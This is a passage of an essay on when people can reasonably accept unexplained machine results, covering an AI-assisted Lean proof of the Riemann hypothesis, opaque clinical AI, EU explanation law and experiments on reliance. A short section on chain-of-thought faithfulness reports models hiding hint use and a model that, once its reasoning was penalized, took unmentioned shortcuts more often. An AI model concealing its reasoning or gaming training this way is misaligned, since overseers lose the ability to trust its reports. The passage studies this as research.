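Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, agrees that this matters. A week before the Riemann announcement, he wrote *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) for the website Proofs and Prompts, about the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October. He believes results that Lean has verified, but says that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians learn by trying to break a claim. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle in three places will fail, and so become convinced that it can't. Friedman's teachers used to challenge what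 he told them, although they seldom disbelieved it. They could accept a claim and still ask for reasons, as could the patient who had already put the milk back in the fridge.

Friedman is right that a mathematician who has only read the Lean communities' announcement is deferring to them. One who runs the code herself defers less, but still has to trust the software and the computer. But people accepted large results on authority long before Lean. A commenter on Calegari's blog points out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof. Different specialists did understand different parts of it, however.

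Thomas Hales puts reliability first. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), which he too wrote before the Riemann proof, he says he cares that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilization can depend on it. His work on the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, shows why. People could follow his argument but had great trouble checking it, and turning it into a formal proof took about 20 years of human work. Hales had an explanation but lacked certainty, which is the reverse of Alpöge's situation.

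An incident from the same week supports Hales. On 20 November Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a rival 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo's proof is much easier to follow than Alpöge's code, but it gives readers no reason to believe its conclusion because it assumes what it sets out to prove.

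Whether to call the Lean code a "proof" seems mostly a matter of words. De Toffoli and Duede accept that such code provides certainty, and Hales, who cares about certainty, could accept that it teaches people little. A mathematician who wants to use the hypothesis as a step in her own work needs only to be certain that it is true, but one who hopes to prove the next theorem by similar means also needs the ideas.

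### Getting an argument out of the code

Within days people had made good progress in extracting those ideas. Jay describes a volunteer project that began by mapping the code. The volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, while the rest builds the tools that the argument needs. Deleting unused code could shorten it by at most about 8%. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition passed all his checks the next day.

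A shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its length, not counting a shared library of known concepts. Length does matter, since nobody can take in 17 million lines, but the edition that Sernau's team wrote for people to read is about four times as long as the one they wrote to be short.

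There is now also a rough account of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into three steps:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a ceiling throughout some very late stretches of numbers, each running from a number Y to Y^(3/2).
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, such a sum would have to break through the ceiling somewhere in those stretches, so it has no zero there.
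3. The function has a symmetry that would turn any stray zero on the left into one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The last two steps use methods that specialists understand well. All the difficulty is in showing that the sums stay below the ceiling, which takes advanced methods from several branches of number theory. Someone who has read only these three steps is like the girl who knows that the batteries caused the fire. They can repeat the explanation accurately but can't tell a friend why the sums stay so low.

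The longer accounts had not closed this gap by the end of November. In 265 pages, Rubinstein deduces the hypothesis from an inequality that serves as the ceiling, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further assumptions without proving any of them outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, in a 73-page account that McBurnett describes, also lists the steps he assumes without proof.

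A readable account may also fail to match the proof that the machine checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the paper OpenAI released on its Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the Lean code released with it. Checking the code therefore did not verify the paper's argument. The same could happen with explanations of the Riemann proof, especially when an AI drafts them. A reader could follow every page and still misunderstand why the theorem is true.

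It is hard to tell how long a full explanation will take. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, in *Quanta Magazine*, described the proof as using most of the number theory of the past fifty years. The proof about the idealized fluid also came with Lean code, but people could read that proof on the day it appeared. So knowing that a machine has checked a proof is little help in predicting how long people will wait for an explanation.

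### What the bare theorem is good for

Mathematicians can already use the result. Yates says that they have proved hundreds of theorems beginning "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of these now hold unconditionally. One is Schoenfeld's bound on the count of primes. Another concerns a method that Gary Miller published in 1976 for testing whether a number is prime, which is sure to be both fast and right if the generalized hypothesis holds. A programmer who uses it needs to know only that the hypothesis is true, much as the builder with the 3-4-5 triangle needs to know only that the corner is square.

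However, he does need to know exactly which hypothesis was proved, because some theorems assume a version for number systems that Alpöge's result doesn't cover in general. Those theorems are still conditional.

Understanding the proof would help with questions that the theorem doesn't answer, such as which of its assumptions matter. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but lacks its direct connection with the primes, and some of its zeros are off the line. So symmetry alone can't keep the zeros on the line. A person who understood the new proof could point to the step that fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, and could then judge whether the proof might work for some other function. The certificate doesn't give anyone this ability to draw similar conclusions from similar reasons.

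For some problems, such by-products are most of what mathematicians hoped to get. A few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that an answer to that problem would hardly change weather forecasting. He feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

So far the Riemann proof has led to further results. Within ten days Axiom had extended its method to whole families of number systems, though McBurnett notes that the extension still depends on three published theorems. Evidently a method can be extended to new cases while people are still working out why it succeeds in the old one. That slightly weakens the practical case for understanding, at least where an AI can do the extending. It doesn't answer Buzzard's complaint, because a machine proof for more functions doesn't help a mathematician who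 wants to know why the zeros lie on the line.

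## When it is reasonable to accept an unexplained machine recommendation

If computers had checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician could accept the result with almost no risk. Few machine recommendations have such strong support. When a program reports that a scan shows a tumour, no separate checker can go through its steps, so the doctor has to rely on how often the program has been right about other scans.

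Many of these programs are opaque, meaning that their users cannot see or follow how they reach their outputs. Programmers train a deep learning system by giving it thousands of scans that doctors have labelled. The system adjusts a very large number of internal weights until its outputs match the labels, without anyone writing its rules. It may be highly accurate, but even its builders may be unable to explain why it picked out a particular scan.

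### Going by results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. Few people would say patients should have gone without these drugs until someone could explain how they work.

Explanations in medicine have also done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A woman who asked her surgeon why she needed such a drastic operation would have heard a clear and sensible answer, which might have persuaded her to have a bigger operation than she needed.

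When nobody understands a disease well, good test results are better evidence than a plausible mechanism. Insisting on an explanation can also lead to deaths. If an opaque program finds 94 of every 100 cancers, and a simpler one whose workings doctors can follow finds 90, a hospital that chooses the simpler program will miss four more cancers in every 100.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a general version of this position, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow the process. For example, a doctor may believe a program's calculation of a chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable about doses. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers and experimental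 data, checks that the results aren't an accident of how the model was built, the successes and failures of earlier systems, and the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that making the system transparent would help as much as people expect. If a second program produces a coloured map of the parts of the scan that supposedly most influenced the first program's output, the doctor has to trust the map, and the second program may be just as hard to follow. But Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that the pair elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing that a system is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's argument.

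### Human experts are opaque too

A doctor who relies on her own judgment may be no better at explaining her decisions than one who relies on a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard of openness that people have never met. People are often wrong about their own motives and are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer can give a reason for turning someone down, but the applicant's scruffy clothes may have influenced him more.

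In 2018 a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this rule might delay some systems. Zerilli and colleagues object that it demanded a kind of openness from machines that people working in fields such as medicine and law can't provide either. The rule could therefore keep new systems out of the fields where they would do the most good.

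They support a legal right to an explanation, but they think it should resemble the explanations people give each other. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a complete record of her brain activity would be no use to them. Similarly, an explanation of a machine's decision should name the few considerations that mattered and leave out the arithmetic.

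Hill rejects the double standard argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Günther and Kasirzadeh also reject it in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, where they hold that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations.

One reason to treat machines differently is that many places may use the same one. Doctors who each misread 5% of scans will often misread different ones, so a second opinion has a good chance of revealing a mistake. But if a hundred hospitals use the same program, a patient whose scan it misreads could get the same wrong answer at all of them. This is a good reason to want more evidence about a machine than about a doctor, but that evidence could come from a larger trial instead of an explanation.

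### What a good record leaves out

A track record is an average over past cases, and it can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are unclear, the program rightly tends to rate their cancer as serious. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still rates unclear scans the same way, so some people have surgery they don't need. This is hard to notice because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks much like one who was cured by surgery.

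The best reply is that hospitals should keep testing the program. Véliz and colleagues think a randomized trial would reveal the unnecessary operations. But the testers also have to know which patients to compare. The program might do equally well for men and women, and for young and old, and still be wrong about patients from one postcode. Testers who knew that it used postcodes would know to compare patients by postcode.

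A system can also be accurate about something other than what the user most needs to know. Suppose a program reliably detects which premature babies are at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Durán and Jongsma point out that, for the sake of safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. They conclude that a reliable output can justify a belief without justifying any particular action. They would like such systems to rank several suitable treatments, with information about the risks, so that patients can choose by their own values.

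If a system recommends chemotherapy without giving reasons, Véliz and colleagues point out, the patient can't tell whether the recommendation depends on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. Even a diagnosis may depend on somebody's idea of a healthy body. Asking the designers can partly solve this problem, because they can say which outcome they trained the system to predict or improve, even if they can't say how it does so.

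Mistakes may also come without warning. A junior doctor facing a case beyond her ability may hesitate or contradict herself, which can alert her patient. A program may present its worst answer in the same way as its best. Véliz and colleagues worry about "automation complacency", the tendency to overestimate how reliable such systems are, and wonder whether doctors who could retrace a recommendation would be less prone to it. They might be, but a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could also make them more complacent. A more direct remedy is for the system to give a probability with each answer, so that users can see which are doubtful.

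The person affected may also want to object. A man whose bank has refused him a loan can't do much with the fact that its system is right 95% of the time. He may be one of the other 5%, but he can't show this unless he knows what counted against him. A defender of opaque systems can reply that the man needs to know which facts about him made the difference, not the weights inside the program, and that he needs to reach a person with the power to change the decision. This seems right, but the defender has then conceded that a good record alone isn't enough for him.

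*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides. It finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act on their own in medicine, but not for rejecting every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, connects this dispute with the older one about preemption. He first asks whether a machine can be an authority. On some accounts it can't, because an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. On others, an authority only has to be better placed than the hearer to provide reliable knowledge.

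Lange adopts a definition from Jäger. Roughly, an authority on a subject is someone who the hearer correctly believes is able and prepared to help him reach his goals in that subject, such as forming true beliefs, because she is much better placed than he is. Lange thinks some AI systems could meet a definition like this, and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. He takes the fact that machines already seem to serve as authorities as a reason to reject any theory that requires an authority to have beliefs. He cites Rico Hauswald as another philosopher who takes the possibility of artificial authorities seriously.

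Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, are more cautious. They point out that people don't usually treat a clock or a calculator as an authority, as they do a doctor. Someone whose washing machine always underestimates when it will finish soon learns to ignore the estimate. But people seem readier to accept a chatbot's output unchecked, because it is in fluent language. They report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on the link to check it against its source. They accept that a chatbot can be a legitimate authority for a limited task. A researcher might use one to summarize articles she has chosen, as long as she understands that it doesn't verify what they say or find the ones she has missed.

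If some machines are authorities, their users have to decide how far to defer to them. Lange considers a view he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that the output of a recognized artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The track-record argument for preemption may even seem stronger for machines, since they don't get tired and can improve quickly.

But Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption also become stronger. An authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and users can easily assume that a system with an impressive record hasn't. Lackey's worry about people who grow up trusting the wrong authorities gets worse when algorithms select what they read, because they may never come across a reason to doubt those authorities. And a doctor who drops her own assessment in favour of an opaque verdict loses the reasons behind her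 assessment without learning any for the verdict.

The contrast between machines and human experts is sometimes overstated. Lange writes that artificial authorities show no hesitation or self-doubt, but many systems report a probability, and a doctor who sees "55%" can tell that the recommendation is uncertain.

He proposes instead that the user should treat the output as one reason among others. In practice she should defer to the system by default, but hold back or reconsider in any of these cases:

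1. The question is outside the field in which people have tested the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange thinks that doctors who have to watch for these cases will be less likely to lose their skills. His proposal also supports human oversight because people can catch errors, not only because somebody has to be responsible. It also explains why people can reasonably distrust a system that nobody has tested properly. He expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. The closest are programs that read one kind of medical image, have been through rigorous clinical testing, and leave doctors free to question odd results.

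This is close to preemption, because when none of the four cases applies, the user defers and her own reasons make no difference to what she believes. Grundmann's defence of preemption makes similar exceptions. A stricter version of the total-evidence view would have the user add her own reasons every time, which risks counting the same evidence twice. Lange's compromise seems more sensible. It requires her to know what the system took into account, but she can often find this out without an explanation of the output. For example, if the program received only the scan, anything the patient told her is evidence the program didn't consider.

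### A system that advises against surgery

Suppose a man of sixty has a painful narrowing of the spine. His surgeon wants to operate, but the hospital's program advises against it and gives no reason. The program has done well in a trial of patients like him, whose surgeons wanted to operate against its advice. The researchers randomly chose who would have the operation. A year later, 70% of those who went without it could walk half a mile, compared with 55% of those who had it.

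If the surgeon knows nothing that sets this man apart from the patients in the trial, she should follow the program's recommendation, because the trial tested this kind of disagreement and on average the surgeons were wrong.

But he might be an exception. Suppose one in ten of these patients has an unusual kind of narrowing, and 80% of that group can walk half a mile after the operation, compared with 30% without it. For the other nine in ten, the figures would be about 52% and 74%. The overall averages would still be 55% and 70%, as in the trial, but advice based on them would be very bad for the unusual patients.

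The surgeon can learn a lot about this without an explanation by asking how the trial turned out for patients with the man's kind of narrowing. If several hundred of them took part, the answer may settle the matter, but if only a dozen did, she will learn little from it.

She can also ask for a probability and ask whether the program's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% turn out that way. The man could then see whether he is choosing between 72% and 70% or between 90% and 40%. Calibration isn't enough, because a program that gave every patient in the trial a 70% chance without surgery would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but couldn't distinguish the unusual patients from the rest.

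A second program could help, but as with two human advisers, their agreement is weaker evidence if both were trained on the same hospital's records. If the programs disagree, the surgeon has a good reason to look at the case again.

She can also change one detail at a time and run the program again. Suppose the advice changes when she enters a weight of 90 kilograms instead of 190. If a clerk typed the wrong figure, she has found the mistake without knowing how the program uses weight.

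However, the answers to these "what if" queries describe the program, not the patient's body. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a system that had learned from hospital records to predict who would die of pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. The records showed that fewer of them died, but this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who added asthma to a patient's details would have seen the predicted risk go down. This would have shown her correctly how the system worked, but it would have been dangerous to conclude that patients with asthma needed less care.

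Even after these checks, the man doesn't know why the operation would probably fail. He can't work out whether a different operation would suit him better, or whether a new technique would change the advice. And if he cares more about sleeping through the night than about walking, the program's success in a trial that measured only walking doesn't show whether the operation would help him sleep.

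On these facts, he would probably be wise to wait. He can still have the operation if he gets worse, but he can't undo it. While he waits, the surgeon can look for something unusual in his case.

### A good argument or a true account

Many systems now give reasons. If the surgeon asks a language model why it advises against the operation, she will get a fluent explanation, which could be a good argument for the advice without being a true account of what produced it.

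Suppose the reasons given against operating are that the narrowing is mild, that mild cases often improve with exercise, and that the man takes a drug that makes bleeding more likely. The surgeon can check these claims. If they are correct, she has good reason to believe the advice, and she and her patient better understand why the operation is a bad idea. This is true even if none of these considerations played a part in producing the advice.

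Now suppose the advice really came from the man's postcode. Patients from his area did badly in the past because the local hospital had a poor surgeon, who has since retired. The paragraph would still be a good argument, but it would hide the fault. The next patient from the same street might need the operation for a severe narrowing and still get the same advice, with an equally fluent paragraph. If the explanation had been only "because of his postcode", which is true but no reason to avoid surgery, the surgeon would have known that something was wrong with the system.

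The same is true of people. A doctor who acts on a hunch may afterwards find an excellent argument for what she did. Her patient can rely on that argument if he can check it, but it won't help her colleagues judge how good her hunches are.

Many models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps influence the answer and tend to make it more accurate. Researchers call them faithful if they reflect how the model actually reached its answer, but Lack and colleagues cite several studies showing that they are not always faithful. Users often don't see the steps in full, and may get only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

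In a 2025 test of faithfulness, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

Training can make a model's written reasoning an even worse guide to what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by what it wrote would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize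 what its models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning may be a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to solve the problem. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes problems that an AI system can't solve without showing its work from simpler ones, such as recognizing an obvious abnormality in an X-ray, where explaining is only a learned habit. Similarly, most people need to write down the steps of a long division, and the steps show where they went wrong. But when someone recognizes a friend in a crowd and then explains how, the explanation may have played no part in the recognition.

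Lack and colleagues conclude that people should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. That seems to go too far, because the surgeon would lose an argument that she can check for herself. She can ignore where the argument came from and judge only its content. She can also test the system by changing the postcode and running it again. If the advice changes, the postcode affects it, whether or not the postcode appears in the argument.

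### What the law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she tried to find out how, the agency said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

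The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Court held that a person significantly affected by a fully automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The right is mainly meant to let people give their side and contest the decision.

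So the Court of Justice of the European Union requires a true account. A persuasive argument that the woman was a bad risk wouldn't satisfy the judgment if her score had come from something else. Checking whether the account is true is harder for her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should also disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency. If a company claims that such information is a trade secret or would reveal other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

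This rule covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so involving a human decision-maker can take a case outside it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organization bases a decision on an AI system's output, even when a human takes part, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use such systems. The person affected can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those banks use to score people's credit, and must not fall under the exception for critical infrastructure.

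Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The EU amended the Act that summer and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendments didn't change dates they didn't address. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

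The right may be hard to use for now. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk under Article 86.

The man with the bad back would probably get little from either law. He and his surgeon make the decision about the operation, so it isn't fully automated. A program that advises on surgery would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but Article 86 doesn't cover the annex of the Act that deals with medical devices. He would have to rely on the surgeon's ordinary duty to tell him about the risks and the alternatives. She can do that by giving him the results of the trial and admitting that she doesn't know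 why the program advised against the operation.

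## What explanations do to people's reliance on machine advice

In experiments with machine advice, people often like an explanation and follow the advice that comes with it, without being right more often than before. The surgeon who couldn't say why the program advised against operating would probably have liked a reason, and might have found the advice easier to follow with one, but she wouldn't necessarily have made a better decision.

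### What people say they want

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors what they would demand of a computer program that gave medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were on the medical school's staff or practised nearby. They rated 15 possible demands from −2 to +2. The demand that the program explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an error in planning treatment ranked 13th (−0.25), and never making a wrong diagnosis ranked 14th (−0.45).

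This doesn't show that the doctors valued explanations more than accuracy. Hardly anyone expects a colleague never to make a mistake, so a low score for "never" may only mean they were being realistic. They also didn't have to give up anything to get an explanation. They may have been unusually interested in the subject too, since more than half had signed up for the course and only 41% of the other doctors who received the questionnaire returned it.

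*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read descriptions of 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for the AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing photographs.

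In a later study, 261 people separately rated how much they cared about explanations from systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. They cared only slightly less when the system was more accurate, and the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, the ratings should have fallen much more, because a system that is right 90% of the time makes a quarter as many mistakes as one that is right 60% of the time. This is some evidence that people want more from an explanation than confidence, though they could still have plenty of doubt about a system that is wrong one time in ten.

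Nussberger and colleagues then had people choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other end for the reverse. On average, people preferred accuracy, both in a study of 112 people and in one of 1,344. The preference was stronger when the stakes were high, although the difference was tiny in the larger study. People had also rated explanations as most important when the stakes were high. Some preference for accuracy was inevitable, because an AI that is never right is of little use even if it is fully explainable.

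People who have longer to think don't always choose accuracy over explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy for decisions about healthcare, but in the other cases they valued explanations as much as accuracy, or more. One of their reasons was that explanations help people learn and improve their prospects. Someone turned down for a job, for example, could use the reason to do better next time.

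All these people were rating imaginary systems. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied advice that people could use, about which jokes someone would find funny. Each person saw how a partner had rated four jokes and then predicted the partner's ratings of eight more (Valley News, 2016). A program made the same predictions using ratings from 454 people. According to the post *It's No Joke*, which draws on a *Forbes* article, 75 pairs took part, including spouses and close friends, and the program was right 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the people.

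People were still reluctant to rely on the program, partly because they thought a person's way of choosing jokes was easier to understand. Nussberger and colleagues report that they avoided it even when they knew it was more accurate. They probably didn't understand the human method any better. A woman who guesses that her husband will like a joke about a boomerang may have little idea how she made the guess, and people often overestimate how well they understand familiar things. An explanation might have persuaded people to use the program by making it seem less strange, without making its predictions more accurate.

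### How to tell whether an explanation has helped

Researchers usually measure reliance by how people respond to right and wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice or corrects wrong advice. Someone who rejects correct advice is underrelying. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, so a doctor who accepts eight of a program's ten mistakes has an overreliance of 80%.

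This score can be misleading. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and she can't tell which cases the program gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow the program every time, which makes her right 95% of the time but gives her an overreliance score of 100%.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical details. A program predicts that both borrowers will repay, and the bank follows its advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the bank relied on the program appropriately only in the first case, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge people by whether they follow the judgment that is more likely to be right, their own or the machine's, given what they know at the time.

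A different test is whether a person and a machine together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that most earlier studies in favour of explanations had not shown this. Explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. The first three rows of the table come from those studies and the last from Bansal and colleagues' own experiment.

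| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging whether a beer review is positive | 82% | 84% | 88% |

When the AI is much better than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise their score. A reassuring picture of a doctor might work as well as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good, so people would gain little by blindly following the AI.

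### Explanations that win agreement

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same with book reviews, or answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI gave them advice and a confidence level. Some people also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced its verdict on a review, or a short argument for its answer to a logic question. Not everyone passed the screening, and about 100 people in each condition completed the task.

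When people saw Marvin's answer and its confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% on their own and 84% for Marvin alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they got 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either.

This average combines two effects that cancel out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of Marvin's answer did better when Marvin was right and worse when it was wrong. Marvin was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about eight, and each extra mistake on those eight offset an extra success on the 42. The highlighting may have encouraged people to stop reading. If a review opens with praise and ends in disgust, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted can easily miss the ending.

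The book reviews were an exception. When Marvin was wrong about them, people who saw highlighted words were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot Marvin's mistakes on this task by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this made them wary of it.

For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the arguments, mostly by shortening explanations from a test-preparation book. The book had no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researcher invented some in the same confident style. These made a competent case for false conclusions, so it isn't surprising that some people believed them.

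In the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the explanations useful when experts chose the words to highlight, compared with 38% when the AI chose them, but the experts' choices didn't significantly improve participants' accuracy. Many participants relied on a simpler signal, the AI's confidence. "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it," one explained.

The people in the experiments above were working for a few dollars. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) instead tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients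 without help and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the AI was systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how accurate they were with it.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program | 75.9% | 77.4% |
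| Biased program | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The harm from the biased program was much larger than the benefit from the standard one, and explanations didn't reliably reduce it. Adding explanations produced a gain of about two points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations might still prevent more than half of the harm, but a hospital couldn't count on them to protect patients from a biased program.

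A smaller experiment had a similar result with a program that wasn't biased. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without help, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of what had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant.

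Some studies report that explanations make clinicians more accurate, but they may not have tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, every piece of advice was correct, so anything that made people more willing to agree would have looked like an improvement.

### Explanations that make checking easier

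Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check an AI's answer about it might as well answer the question alone, or hope the AI is right. If this is right, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

They tested this with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some people saw only its answer. Others also saw its route highlighted, and the route passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

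In the small mazes, the line made no difference to overreliance, because people could easily find the way out themselves. In the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the answer. They could follow the line and check whether it crossed a wall, which is much quicker than searching the whole maze.

Another group got the same route in words, such as "left, up, right, up". The words gave the same information as the line but were tedious to follow, and this group accepted as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. For 15 others, the line turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

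People also checked more when they had more to gain, accepting fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, 76 people valued an explanation more when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use. They seem to have valued it mostly because it saved them work.

Researchers have also tried other ways to make people more careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to do something first, such as wait, before they could see the AI's explanation. They accepted less of the wrong advice but also less of the correct advice, so they gained nothing overall. They performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments on diagnosing invented diseases, in which researchers told people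 about the AI's errors instead of explaining its answers.

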